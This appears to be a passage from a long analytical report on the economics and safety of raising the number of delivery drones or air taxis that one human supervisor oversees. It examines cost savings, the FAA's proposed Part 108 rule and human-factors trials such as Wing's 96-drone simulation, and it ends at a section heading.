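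Delivery platforms' volume targets add to the pressure. Uber is investing in Zipline and working with it, starting in Dallas and Houston, and Daleo reports that the two companies want to go far beyond one million deliveries a day. The California Attorney General (2026), in a comment on an FAA environmental review, cites a report that puts Amazon's goal at 500 million packages a year by drone, or about 1.4 million a day. Amazon had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages this way in 2026 as of August.

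The company then has to ask the regulator for permission to fly that much. Zipline's plan for up to 130,000 deliveries a day in Arizona is 13% of the Uber target, so eight regions of that size would reach it. Walsh describes up to 65 charging stations and 1,300 pickup points in each of the Phoenix and Tucson areas. Each station would average 1,000 deliveries a day, about 12 times the number at Manna's base in Blanchardstown.

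The FAA's draft assessment of the Arizona plan examines noise, wildlife and other environmental effects, and the public has until 7 December 2026 to comment. The number of drones per supervisor is a separate question. But once Zipline has permission for 130,000 deliveries a day and has built the stations, a low ratio would mean either a very large payroll or a lot of idle equipment.

The figure of 20,800 drones in the air is probably too high. Zipline has planned for one million deliveries a day from a fleet of 20,000 drones, each making 50, so it couldn't have 20,800 in the air. Zipline may fly more than 12 hours a day. In Arizona, the FAA expects about 95% of flights between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. and the rest overnight. On that schedule, one million deliveries would keep about 15,800 drones in the air during the day, or about 10,600 if each flight took ten minutes. Even 10,600 drones would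 need about 530 supervisors on duty at a ratio of 1:20.

### A small saving on a very large number of flights

Raising the ratio from 1:20 to 1:50 saves $3.90 per flight hour in the example, or 98 cents per delivery. At one million deliveries a day, the drones would fly about 91 million hours a year, and the same change would save about $356 million.

| Operator ratio | Supervisors on duty, every place full | Supervisors on duty, use rate of 0.5 | Supervision cost per year | Saving from the previous row |
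|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 20,800 | 41,700 | $11.9 billion | – |
| 1:3 | 6,900 | 13,900 | $4.0 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 1:10 | 2,080 | 4,170 | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 1:20 | 1,040 | 2,080 | $593 million | $593 million |
| 1:50 | 417 | 833 | $237 million | $356 million |
| 1:100 | 208 | 417 | $119 million | $119 million |

The costs assume a use rate of 0.5, so they are based on the larger of the two staffing numbers. At full use, the costs and savings would be half as large. Ten-minute flights would reduce them by a third.

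A saving of $356 million a year can justify a lot of engineering. At 500,000 flight hours a year, $10 million of extra development took about five years to pay for itself on this step. A saving of $356 million a year would recover that $10 million in about ten days, and $500 million in 17 months. Investors also tend to value a recurring saving at several times its yearly amount. At ten times yearly profit, this one would add almost $3.6 billion to the company's value, before tax.

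The more a company flies, the higher the ratio at which it makes sense to stop. With H flight hours a year, assigning one more aircraft to each supervisor saves:

Yearly saving = H × L(1) / (N(N + 1))

Suppose each extra aircraft per supervisor costs $1 million a year in software and testing, however much the company flies. With L(1) at $130, a company that flies 500,000 hours a year should stop raising the ratio at 1:8, and one that flies 91 million should stop at 1:109. The stopping point rises roughly with the square root of hours flown, so a company that flies about 180 times as much stops at a ratio about 14 times higher. In practice, each step probably costs more than the one before, so both companies would stop sooner. Any sensors the higher ratio required would also cost more in a larger fleet. But the larger company would still have good reason to seek a higher ratio than would be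 worthwhile for the smaller one.

Competition could add to the pressure. The 98 cents is only 5 to 7% of the $14 to $20 that Zipline charges its business partners per delivery, but it is a quarter of Manna's estimated $4 cost. If prices fall towards $4, a company operating at 1:20 may struggle to match the prices of a rival at 1:50.

A company of this size could get most of the saving without a higher ceiling by pooling many cities and keeping each desk fuller. Raising the use rate from 0.5 to 0.9 at 1:20 would save $264 million a year, about three quarters of what the move to 1:50 would save. Supervisors would then have an average of 18 drones in the air instead of ten, which would also add to their work, but no regulator would have to approve a new maximum. The pressure for a higher ratio would remain, because going from 1:20 to 1:50 with the desks 90% full would still save another $198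 million a year.

### The ratios companies already have

The US default of one small drone per person dates from 2016. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* reproduces the FAA's reasoning that a crew member's duties take a lot of real-time concentration.

Companies elsewhere have moved well beyond 1:1. The Australian drone company Swoop Aero had a ratio of 1:5 in 2022, and Wing's ratio in Australia is 1:50. Manna's ratio in Ireland is 1:20, far above the 1:4 that Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol called typical in Europe.

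| Company | Aircraft per person | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Swoop Aero, Australia, 2022 | 5 | Maximum |
| Wing, Australia | 50 | Maximum |
| Wing, slides for ICAO | 32 | Maximum, with a separate limit of six nests |
| Manna, Ireland | 20 | Maximum one pilot can monitor |
| Flytrex, Dallas, 2026 | 10 | Most that one supervisor has at his busiest |
| Zipline, United States, 2026 | "Multiple" | Description in a job advertisement |
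| Amazon, Houston, 2026 | All active flights in a region | Description in a job advertisement |

Wing's two maximums presumably apply to different places or dates. Flytrex's figure of ten is the number of drones one person supervises at the busiest moments, so the company's permit may allow more. Flytrex's drones deliver within three miles, according to Newsroom America. If each of these short flights took ten minutes, ten drones would make up to 60 deliveries an hour.

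The limits for the large US delivery companies depend on individual approvals. The California Attorney General describes pilots who oversee several flights at once and take manual control if something goes wrong. The FAA authorises these services by certifying the company as an air carrier and then amending its operations specifications, which define what it may do. The FAA's strategy report *Drone Normalization* (2026) counts seven drone operators with this certificate. The advertisements from Zipline and Amazon describe what a supervisor does, but they don't establish the maximum the FAA allows.

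Individual approval lets the FAA set a limit that suits each aircraft and its software. It also gives companies a reason to keep asking for higher limits, since an approval in one place can serve as a precedent in another. At Wing's Australian ratio, 417 supervisors on duty could cover the entire Uber and Zipline target if each supervised the maximum number of aircraft.

### What Part 108 would change

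Part 108, the rule the FAA proposed in August 2025 for routine BVLOS flight, would shift responsibility from the pilot to the company. According to the FAA, companies with larger or riskier operations would need an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and flight coordinators to oversee flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that certification doesn't fit the operations it envisions, because greater autonomy is changing the pilot's role. The company would be responsible for training its own staff.

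In 2016 the FAA limited how many drones a pilot could fly at once because a person can concentrate on only so much. Its *Drone Normalization*, published ten years later, presents automation as a way to rely less on individual decisions and actions. If the software does make most of the decisions, a limit based on a pilot's concentration makes less sense, though someone still has to handle whatever the software can't.

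The proposal combines case-by-case review with a general safety requirement instead of setting a fixed maximum ratio. A company may not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions (Nilsson, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, 2025).

The reference to emergencies could be the strictest part of the requirement. In the earlier storm example, the last of 20 drones waits 38 minutes for attention. Read literally, the requirement would rule out 1:20 for such drones but might allow 1:50 for drones that can all land safely by themselves. Much would depend on which emergencies the FAA asked companies to plan for.

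The proposal's limit on fleet size does not set how many aircraft each supervisor may oversee. According to Nilsson, a company delivering packages under a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, could have up to 100 aircraft weighing up to 55 pounds each. One supervisor could oversee all 100, or each aircraft could have its own supervisor. A company with a larger fleet would need an operating certificate, which involves a more thorough review and a formal system for managing safety.

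At 50 deliveries per drone per day, a company with 100 drones would make 5,000 deliveries a day. Going from 1:20 to 1:50 would save it at most $1.8 million a year in the example, compared with $356 million at the volume Uber and Zipline want. Companies with certificates would therefore face the strongest financial pressure to raise the ratio, and the FAA would also examine them more closely.

Part 108 could lower labour costs even if ratios stayed the same. If coordinators without a pilot's certificate earned 20% less, a company at 1:20 would save as much as it would by moving to 1:25. At one million deliveries a day, the saving would be about $119 million a year. The rule would not help Wisk's 1:3 plan, because it doesn't allow drones to carry people (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025).

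The final text may differ. It went to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July 2026, according to Ryan, and the FAA had not published it by 6 December, the day before the legal deadline.

### What companies and unions asked for

Amazon and Wing helped shape the proposal before the FAA published it. Both had representatives on a committee the agency convened in June 2021, and CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that the committee's 70 recommendations became the basis for Part 108. The FAA (2025) received 1,025,014 comments on the published version.

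Much of the debate has been about collisions. Daleo reports that pilot groups fear the proposal would increase the risk to crewed aircraft. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period specifically for questions about right of way and equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) sorts the main objections under eight headings, none of which is the number of aircraft per coordinator. Companies may have seen little reason to raise it, since the proposal already lets them argue for the ratio they want.

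Some of their other requests would still make higher ratios easier. According to UAS Vision's *Amazon Comments on Proposed FAA Drone Regulations*, Amazon asked the FAA to make all low-flying crewed aircraft electronically visible. Drones could then avoid them automatically without finding them by camera or radar, which should mean fewer alerts for supervisors. It would also save money on sensors, since every $1,000 of equipment per drone adds $20 million to the cost of a 20,000-drone fleet. Owners of crewed aircraft would instead have to pay for the equipment that makes their aircraft visible, and CSIS reports that general aviation groups think many older aircraft can't reasonably be expected to have it.

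Industry associations also wanted a simple way to move existing waivers into the new system, which would presumably let companies keep their current ratios without justifying them again. The Drone Service Providers Alliance and other groups objected to the FAA reviewing every area where a company wants to fly, and preferred clear criteria that companies could check for themselves. Their objection was about areas, but applying the same approach to ratios would make it much easier to go from 1:20 to 1:50.

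DLA Piper reports that many commenters objected to limiting coordinators to high-level commands, because skilled pilots could no longer take over directly. Someone flying one drone by hand can't pay much attention to 49 others, so removing manual control eliminates one obstacle to a high ratio, but it also removes a last resort when the automation fails.

The industry was divided over licences too. The trade association AUVSI supported the new supervisor and coordinator roles, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Issues Initial Analysis of FAA’s Part 108 BVLOS NPRM*. DroneUp, a drone company, opposed removing the remote pilot and wanted stricter training for coordinators. Transport unions went further. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, asked in its comment, *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), for certification equivalent to that of commercial pilots on crewed aircraft.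 It also called the proposed five hours of supervised experience too low, pointing to the 25-hour minimum in other commercial flying.

The extra hours would be cheap. In the example, a company making one million deliveries a day at a 1:20 ratio would need about 5,700 supervisors on its payroll. Another 20 hours each would cost $5.7 million, or $11.4 million with an instructor on the same pay beside every trainee. The higher figure is about 2% of the yearly cost of supervision.

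Full commercial training could cost far more. McKinsey's figures imply a cost of $67,000 to $100,000 per person for air taxi pilots. At that rate, training 5,700 supervisors would cost $380 million to $570 million, while training the roughly 2,300 that the company would need at 1:50 would cost $150 million to $230 million. A stricter licence might prepare each supervisor better, but it would also give companies another reason to employ fewer of them.

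## What tests of human supervisors have found

In simulator trials, Wing pilots each supervised up to 96 delivery drones with no sign of overload. In another simulation, certified pilots began to struggle with four firefighting aircraft. The pilots were doing very different jobs, which helps explain the difference in results.

### Six Wing pilots with up to 96 drones

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most thorough test of a high supervision ratio so far. PIC stands for pilot in command, Wing's title for its remote supervisors. The researchers, most of them from Oregon State University, used Wing's delivery simulator at a Wing training facility, and Wing's staff triggered the scripted events. Funding came through the Universities Space Research Association.

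The six pilots were men aged 28 to 45 who had been in the job for between one month and four and a half years. A seventh took part, but the researchers dropped his results because the simulator had the wrong settings.

Each pilot did two one-hour trials on the same day. In the first, three of the six pilots had an average of 27 drones in the air, flying from ten nests, and the other three had an average of 31, flying from 24 nests. In the second, all six had 24 nests and an average of 76 drones in the air, with a peak of 96.

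The pilots worked with two screens. One showed Wing's drones and a short coded weather report. The other showed a chat window and crewed aircraft over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. Most of the crewed aircraft were real and flying at the time.

Every trial had six ten-minute parts. Nothing unusual happened in three of them. In another, one simulated crewed aircraft came close enough to need watching, and in another, two did. In the last part, the weather became too bad for deliveries.

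The pilots had few decisions to make. They could pause the system, which stops new take-offs while the drones already in the air finish their trips. The researchers left out the other option, ordering drones to land at once, because pilots very rarely use it, and designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that they wouldn't require a pause. Only the weather called for action, and that action was the same for 30 drones as for 90.

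To measure workload, the researchers fitted the pilots with sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, pupil size, blinking, voice and forearm muscle activity. An algorithm turned the readings into a score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more means overload and less than 20 means too little to do. The pilots also rated their own workload twice in each ten-minute part and answered three questions about the situation.

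| | 27 drones, 10 nests | 31 drones, 24 nests | 76 drones, 24 nests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Workload predicted by a planning model | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |
| Workload measured by sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by the pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Average workload barely changed and stayed near the bottom of the normal range. The pilots rated their own workload even lower. They rated seven kinds of workload from 1 to 7, so the lowest possible score after conversion is 14.3. A score of 18.4 corresponds to an average rating of about 1.3.

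When two crewed aircraft were nearby, having more drones raised workload slightly but reliably in the later minutes of that part of the test, though workload stayed far below the overload threshold. A single crewed aircraft also raised workload a little, by about the same amount whether the pilot had 29 drones or 76.

Eye tracking helps to explain why the number of drones mattered so little. The pilots mainly watched crewed aircraft, and adding drones doesn't increase the number of those. In the trial with 76 drones, 54% of the pilots' glances went to the map of crewed aircraft and 19% to the display of Wing's drones. With fewer drones, the shares were about 45% and 23%. The pilots also used the displays less in the second trial, averaging 206 clicks and other actions, compared with 263 in the first.

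### A planning model that predicted overload

The predictions in the table come from IMPRINT Pro, software for estimating workload and staffing needs. It normally adds the same amount of work for every aircraft. Adams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for drones that mostly look after themselves, because people can scan a busy screen without studying every item in turn. They replaced the straight line with a curve that flattens as the number of aircraft rises:

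w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of monitoring n aircraft, a is the workload of monitoring one, and r sets how quickly workload grows with n. The researchers chose r = 0.5, based on earlier work with military robot swarms and an FAA-funded project on pilots with several drones. With that value, going from 29 drones to 76 increases the workload by 18%. If workload were proportional to the number of drones, it would be 2.6 times as high.

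Even with the gentler curve, the model predicted overload in every trial. For the ten minutes with two crewed aircraft and the larger fleet, the model gave a score of 119, while the sensors gave 27. One reason is that the model treated the two encounters as separate jobs, whereas a pilot can often watch both aircraft on the same map.

The failed prediction is weaker evidence for high ratios than it may seem. The model overestimated workload by a factor of 2.7 with only about 29 drones, so it described the job poorly at any ratio. Scaled down to fit the first trial, its predictions still imply that the workload score would rise from about 29 to 34 in the second. The measured score rose by less than half a point, but 34 would also have been well within the normal range.

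*Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) also examines whether the ratio drives workload when the aircraft are highly autonomous. An accurate model would let a company estimate a safe ratio before putting anyone in a simulator. For now, the gap between 119 and 27 is a good reason to test with people as well.

### Practice, easy questions and a missed weather update

Every pilot did the trial with 76 drones second, so practice could have hidden some extra work. Practice clearly had an effect during the first trial, when average workload fell from about 33 in the first quiet period to 25 in the last, and many pilots said they hadn't known what to expect at the start. That eight-point drop is larger than the five-point rise the scaled-down model implies.

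In the last quiet period, when everyone had settled in, the score was 27.7 with 76 drones and about 24.9 with 29. This difference is small compared with the normal variation in scores, and the researchers found no reliable effect of drone numbers across all the quiet periods. But it is in the direction the usual theory predicts. Starting half the pilots on the larger fleet would have made the result much easier to interpret.

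The simulator put an average of 90 drones in the air during the first week of trials but only 62 during the second (the figure of 76 is the average of the two weeks), and the researchers couldn't find out why. This unplanned difference provides a partial check on whether workload depends on the number of drones. The two groups' workload scores were similar, and both groups were in their second trial, so they had had the same amount of practice. But each week had so few pilots that the trials could easily have missed a modest difference in workload.

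The questions on situation awareness were easy, which makes the high scores less impressive. Pilots answered the same three questions each time. One asked which nearby aircraft was flying most erratically, and in the quiet periods the researchers accepted any aircraft on the screen. The other two asked whether the pilot expected the system's status or operability to change in the next few minutes, and the right answer was almost always "no". Someone who always answered "no" and named a random aircraft would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions right, or 78%.

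Other researchers use a stricter method, freezing the simulation to ask people where the aircraft are, what is happening to them and what they will do next. *FleetScape* (2026) uses this method to test drone pilots who supervise fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones on a mixed-reality map. Adams and colleagues didn't ask the first of these questions, which tests whether people notice what is there.

The pilots did worst on the one event that required action. In the first trial, more than two minutes after the weather changed, four of the six apparently still hadn't paused deliveries, and three of those four hadn't after nearly six minutes. This happened even though the researchers had told all but the first two pilots to expect an update about 45 minutes into the trial, give or take ten. Seven of the 12 answers that depended on noticing the change were wrong. Only two were wrong in the second trial,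 probably because the pilots had learned what to look for.

The pilots had about 29 drones each in the first trial, so the high ratio can't have caused their slow reactions there, but the display may have. Wing's usual weather tools show live conditions that the researchers couldn't alter, so they showed the weather as a line of text on a slide. In their example, only a few characters change when the wind rises from 12 to 22 knots. The pilot of the Melbourne drone show that ended with 427 drones in the harbour also missed a wind reading on the screen.

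A higher ratio makes the same delay more serious. If each flight lasts 15 minutes, keeping 29 drones in the air takes about two take-offs a minute, and keeping 76 up takes about five. A pilot who reacts six minutes late would send about 12 more drones into bad weather in the first case and about 30 in the second. Workload scores can't measure this risk, because a problem doesn't add to a pilot's workload until the pilot notices it.

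The results from Adams and colleagues support the claim that when the automation works and the supervisor has few decisions to make, an hour with 76 drones can be about as easy as an hour with 29. They write that their results "debunk" the theory that supervising more drones harms a pilot's performance, but that goes too far for a study of six pilots who all did the trials in the same order of difficulty.

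The trials also kept the territory the same. In practice, a company that assigns more drones to each supervisor may also assign more cities, which would bring more crewed traffic and several kinds of weather. The comparison between ten and 24 nests hints at the possible effect. Pilots with 24 nests used the displays nearly twice as often as those with ten, although they had almost the same number of drones and no higher workload. But each group had only three pilots, and the number of actions varied widely between people, from 83 in one trial to 548 in another.

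The researchers planned a second phase to vary the size of the area, the density of drones and the geography, but they don't seem to have published the results yet. Those results would be more informative than another test with a larger fleet over the same map.

### Fewer aircraft, more work for each

Delivery drones become harder to supervise when they need individual instructions. NASA began working with Uber in early 2020 on the procedures, job roles and control screens for delivering food by drone (Smith, Monk and colleagues, 2021). In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) then tested what happens when part of the airspace suddenly closes and several drones need new routes at once. Participants rerouted the drones manually in some runs and with automated help in others.

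With automated help, participants responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported significantly lower workload. They nearly always kept the drones out of the closed airspace with or without it, so counting only successes would have missed the extra time and effort needed without help, which could matter a great deal on a busier day. Hills and other terrain also added work, because participants often had to send a drone more than one new route before it was clear.

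The COVID-19 pandemic kept the participants out of the laboratory, so they spoke their commands to a researcher who worked the controls. This probably slowed every response. It may also have exaggerated the benefit of automation, if manual rerouting took more talking. The researchers considered the method effective, but the response times are a poor guide to how quickly a supervisor working the controls directly would act.

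Adams and Sanchez also led a simulation with far fewer aircraft but much more for each pilot to do. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes how certified pilots each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft that dropped water or fire retardant on a wildfire. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, but the pilot had to listen to the "air boss" coordinating the firefighting, send commands such as take-off, and confirm each instruction by radio. There was no control tower, so the pilot also had to listen to the crews of other aircraft and change routes to avoid those aircraft.

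The wildfire pilots managed four aircraft even in complex situations, but their performance deteriorated when they had to avoid other traffic. It was worst when two aircraft entered the area at the same time from places far apart. At Wing, by contrast, the ten minutes with two crewed aircraft produced some of the lowest workload scores of the trial. This is probably because Wing's pilots only had to watch and decide whether to pause, while the wildfire pilots had to fix the problem themselves and might miss a radio instruction while doing so. The university's account gives no scores or number of participants, so the size of the decline is unknown.

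Some of the same people led both simulations, and the sensors were similar, which makes the contrast more convincing than one between unrelated laboratories. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), Adams compared three kinds of operation at a NASA working group meeting in July 2025 and likewise concluded that communication requirements, rather than the number of aircraft, drove changes in workload and performance.

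Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes research by Adams in which one person supervised more than 100 ground and air robots. The trials ran over four years at military training sites with mock city streets, where buildings interrupted communications. According to Adams, quoted in DroneDJ, the swarm commanders' workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions.

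The swarms weren't much larger than Wing's fleet at its peak of 96, so size alone is unlikely to explain why swarm commanders were often overloaded while the people supervising Wing's fleet nearly had too little to do. A swarm commander directs a mission as it unfolds, while Wing's software assigns and completes deliveries automatically. The swarm result still offers some encouragement for high ratios because people coped with short peaks in workload, though they might not cope with a peak that lasts as long as a storm.

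### Would ten aircraft be a different job from four?

In a paper that Aerospace America describes, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center report that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably need a new screen design. Operators said that monitoring ten vehicles would leave them much less attention for the rest of the control station.

This finding is based on operators' opinions of still mock-ups of a screen with ten vehicles. Nobody supervised ten moving ones. The researchers did fly five real drones at once, but each person monitored only one. They then ran simulations in which operators monitored several aircraft and gave feedback. The operators thought they could handle only one problem at a time and would need automation to take over routine work so that they were free for emergencies.

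Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, took the result to mean that more than four aircraft per person would be problematic. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, said the answer depends on what the operator has to do. The evidence fits his view better, because people looking at an unfamiliar screen full of data may well underestimate how many aircraft they could handle after training, or with a screen that hides whatever is going normally.

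The control software was also still being developed. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) reports on two earlier tests of it, one with six operators and one with seven, each controlling one vehicle. The operators rated the software's overall usability highly but rated the quality of its information lower. During the tests, the aircraft couldn't send the software full data about what their automation was doing. An operator who can't see what the automation is about to do has to check each aircraft more closely, which takes more time with every aircraft added.

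The Langley team has since studied how interruptions affect a supervisor's awareness of several aircraft. Dealing with one aircraft interrupts the monitoring of the others, and the supervisor may not notice what changed in the meantime. Chancey and Politowicz (2024) describe the experiment in *NASA Study*. Participants watch recordings of two or four air taxis. A memory task interrupts them for shorter or longer periods, and they then answer questions about each aircraft's position, altitude and next move. The researchers expected awareness to be worse with four aircraft than with two. As of October 2024, they had tested eight of a planned 30 people and had no results to report.

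Chancey and Politowicz also reviewed earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, students watched one, two or three videos. Those who were interrupted understood the situation less well afterwards, but were no worse at noticing basic facts. Several other experiments found no statistically significant effect on awareness.

The review lists limits from earlier research of two to eight aircraft per person, and up to 12 for missiles. It also mentions a Zipline operation with 24 drones per person. On the question of how many vehicles one person can handle, it quotes a 2007 paper's phrase, "it depends". The experiments it lists used different machines, tasks and levels of automation, so averaging their limits would be meaningless.

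Passing aircraft to a colleague can reduce interruptions, but the two people then have to coordinate. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) uses a desktop simulation to study how much work this coordination adds. Most of the other tests had one person supervise alone, so they are of limited help to a company that plans to share its fleet among a team.

### Three air taxis and a simulated control tower

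Wisk (2026) announced in July that it had completed a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor oversaw three autonomous air taxis, the ratio Wisk plans to start with. The aircraft followed fixed instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport in the San Francisco Bay Area. The supervisors worked in Wisk's laboratory, which was linked to NASA's full-scale simulator of an airport control tower.

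Wisk and NASA's test was more realistic than Wing's in one important way, because the supervisors had to talk to air traffic controllers. The controllers used their existing tools and procedures, and other traffic was flying in the same airspace. The test included normal flights and contingencies, some of which Wisk describes as worst-case scenarios.

The teams measured how long supervisors took to answer calls and complete tasks, as well as their situation awareness and workload. For workload, they used two standard questionnaires. NASA's Task Load Index covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, and the Bedford scale measures how much spare capacity a person has left.

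Wisk's announcement gives no scores for any of these measures, nor the number of supervisors who took part. Wisk says the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of 1:3, and it may well do so, but a supervisor with plenty of spare capacity and one who only just kept up could both have completed the same flights. Sadler and colleagues' participants nearly always succeeded with and without automation, but their response times, route efficiency and workload ratings differed. Response times and workload would matter most for assessing the 1:3 ratio.

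Spare capacity also matters for Wisk's later plans, because radio calls alone could fill most of a supervisor's time at 1:10, judging by Saephan and Sadler's timings. Wisk expects communication with controllers to become more standardised and eventually digital. If that happens, a test at 1:3 with voice radio may be a poor guide to the workload at higher ratios, which would depend on how well the digital system works.

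Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* (2025) explains that, before running simulations with people, the company uses software to model sequences of tasks and predict how heavy the workload could be. This is a sensible way to find obvious problems early. But the model in the Wing study was wrong by a factor of about three, and a different model could be just as wrong in the other direction.

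### Why the results differ

The tests agree better when they are sorted by the work each aircraft creates than by the number of aircraft.

| Test | Aircraft per person | Work on individual aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, Wing deliveries | 27–76 on average | Almost none | Workload stayed normal |
| Sadler and colleagues, deliveries | Several | New routes around closed airspace | Automation reduced time and workload |
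| Oregon State University, wildfire | 4 | Commands, radio replies, avoiding traffic | Performance fell during conflicts |
| Rorie and colleagues, large drones | Up to 5 | New routes to avoid traffic | Two conflicts at once doubled response times |
| Aerospace America, NASA Langley | Several, with mock-ups of 10 | Monitoring each aircraft | Operators expected to lose track at 10 |
| Wisk, air taxis | 3 | Supervision, calls to controllers | No scores released |

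Some of a supervisor's work, such as watching the weather and the crewed traffic over a city, covers the whole fleet and stays about the same when the company adds drones there. The rest comes from individual aircraft and grows with each one added. Wing's pilots had almost entirely the first kind of work, while the wildfire pilots had a lot of the second.

As a rough example, if the shared work takes 15 minutes of every hour and each drone needs another six seconds of attention per flight hour, supervising 76 drones takes about 23 minutes of each hour. If each aircraft is instead an air taxi that needs 4.6 minutes of radio calls per flight hour, the amount implied by Saephan and Sadler's timings, supervising three takes 29 minutes and supervising ten takes 61, which is more than the supervisor has.

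Radio calls are especially awkward because the supervisor can't choose when to take them, whereas someone watching a map can look away for a few seconds. A controller expects a prompt reply, and the supervisor has to remember which aircraft the call was for. In the wildfire simulation, pilots could fail to understand an instruction because they were busy steering another aircraft away from a collision. Small delivery drones mostly avoid this problem because they fly low and their supervisors seldom need to speak to controllers.

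Automation matters just as much, especially the ability to resolve a conflict without help. Wing's drones can respond to unexpected events by themselves, so when a helicopter approaches, the pilot can watch rather than intervene. In Rorie and colleagues' test, the pilot had to redirect the drone, so when two conflicts happened at once, one drone had to wait. If Wing's drones had needed the same help, its pilots would probably have found 76 of them much harder to supervise. An air taxi that could avoid traffic and answer controllers by itself might be nearly as easy to supervise as a delivery drone.

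Supervising Wing's drones was easy in large part because one command could cover the whole fleet. Air taxis can't rely on this to the same extent because they are larger and carry passengers. A supervisor can pause every drone delivery in a city because of a doubtful weather report, and the worst result is usually some late meals. Stopping new air taxi departures solves only part of the problem, since the aircraft already in flight need somewhere to land. The supervisor may have to agree on a different plan with controllers for each one.

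The number of aircraft can also be a proxy for other factors that limit a supervisor. DroneLife's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026) quotes Samantha Emerson, who leads Aptima's work for the group, as saying that the true limit depends on the density of other traffic, the size of the area and the person's role. A company that doubles its ratio by adding a second city may change all three, whereas doubling it by flying more drones over one suburb changes them little.

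The Wing result is therefore good evidence about Wing's system on an ordinary day, but much weaker evidence about companies such as Flytrex, whose supervisors must be able to take over a drone.

Even for Wing, the trials covered only part of the job. The scripted events didn't include a broken drone, a lost radio link or a fault in the automation, and the pilots didn't have to talk to ground staff. Each trial lasted only an hour, so the trials couldn't measure how well pilots notice a change in the weather near the end of a long, quiet shift. Workload scores were so close to the lower limit that boredom may be a greater danger than overload on most days. Adding drones won't necessarily reduce the boredom, because the pilots' scores hardly rose when the fleet more than doubled.

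## Whether the pressure is outrunning the evidence

Nobody has shown whether the highest ratios in companies' plans are safe. Delivery companies are relying on ratios that look manageable on an ordinary day, with little evidence about rare failures. Air taxi companies such as Wisk have even less evidence, but they aren't carrying passengers yet, so they still have time to gather more.

### Ratios that came before the tests

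Keeney in 2015 and McKinsey in January 2023 had assumed high ratios in their cost forecasts before Adams and colleagues published their trials with Wing's pilots in August 2024. Wisk and NASA tested a 1:3 ratio in 2026, but Wisk's plans assume a much higher one. A business plan has to assume some ratio, but a company will find a disappointing test result much harder to accept once it has designed an aircraft around that ratio.

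Developers also help to run the tests. Wing's trials used its own simulator and pilots, which is hard to avoid when nobody else has the system. The choice of what to test matters more. Adams and colleagues expected from the start that the number of drones and nests would have "little if any impact" on performance, and postponed testing the factors they thought would matter until a second phase. That is a reasonable way to establish a baseline, but it provides only weak support for declaring a ratio safe.

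### What 24 events can rule out

In the trial with the larger fleet, each of the six Wing pilots faced three encounters with crewed aircraft and one change in the weather, or 24 events in total. Even if they had handled all 24 without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 12%. If p is the chance of missing an event, the chance of no misses in n events is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that fits a perfect record at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

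p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At least one pilot apparently hadn't reacted nearly six minutes after the weather changed, which raises the limit to 18%.

| Events | Misses | Highest true miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 11.7% |
| 24 | 1 | 18.3% |
| 24 | 2 | 24.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

These limits treat the 24 events as independent, but they involved only six people. If some supervisors always cope and others never do, the effective sample size is six, and even a perfect result would be consistent with up to 39% of supervisors being unable to cope.

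Suppose each supervisor's desk has one event a week that needs a prompt response. A miss rate of 12% would mean about six misses a year at each desk, while a rate of 0.1% would mean about one every 19 years. At the volume Uber and Zipline want, with 833 supervisors on duty at a ratio of 1:50, a 0.1% miss rate would still mean about 43 misses a year across all desks.

Small tests are also a poor way to compare ratios. Suppose supervisors miss 5% of events at 1:20 and 10% at 1:50. A test with 24 events at each ratio would find a statistically significant difference less than one time in ten. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 430 events at each ratio. Finding no significant difference in a small test is therefore weak evidence that two ratios are equally safe.

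To support a claim of equal safety, researchers have to decide beforehand how much worse the higher ratio may be, then collect enough data to rule out anything worse. With a miss rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, they would need nearly 5,900 events at each ratio.

Larger tests wouldn't be very expensive. At four events an hour, as in Wing's trials, 3,000 events would take 750 hours of supervisors' time, or about $61,000 at Wing's pay with benefits. People who face an event every 15 minutes probably stay more alert than they would on a normal shift, so one event per eight-hour shift would be a fairer test, at a cost of about $1.9 million. By going from 1:20 to 1:50, a company making one million deliveries a day would recover that in two days, and a company flying 500,000 hours a year would recover it in about a year.

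### Two drones and one crane

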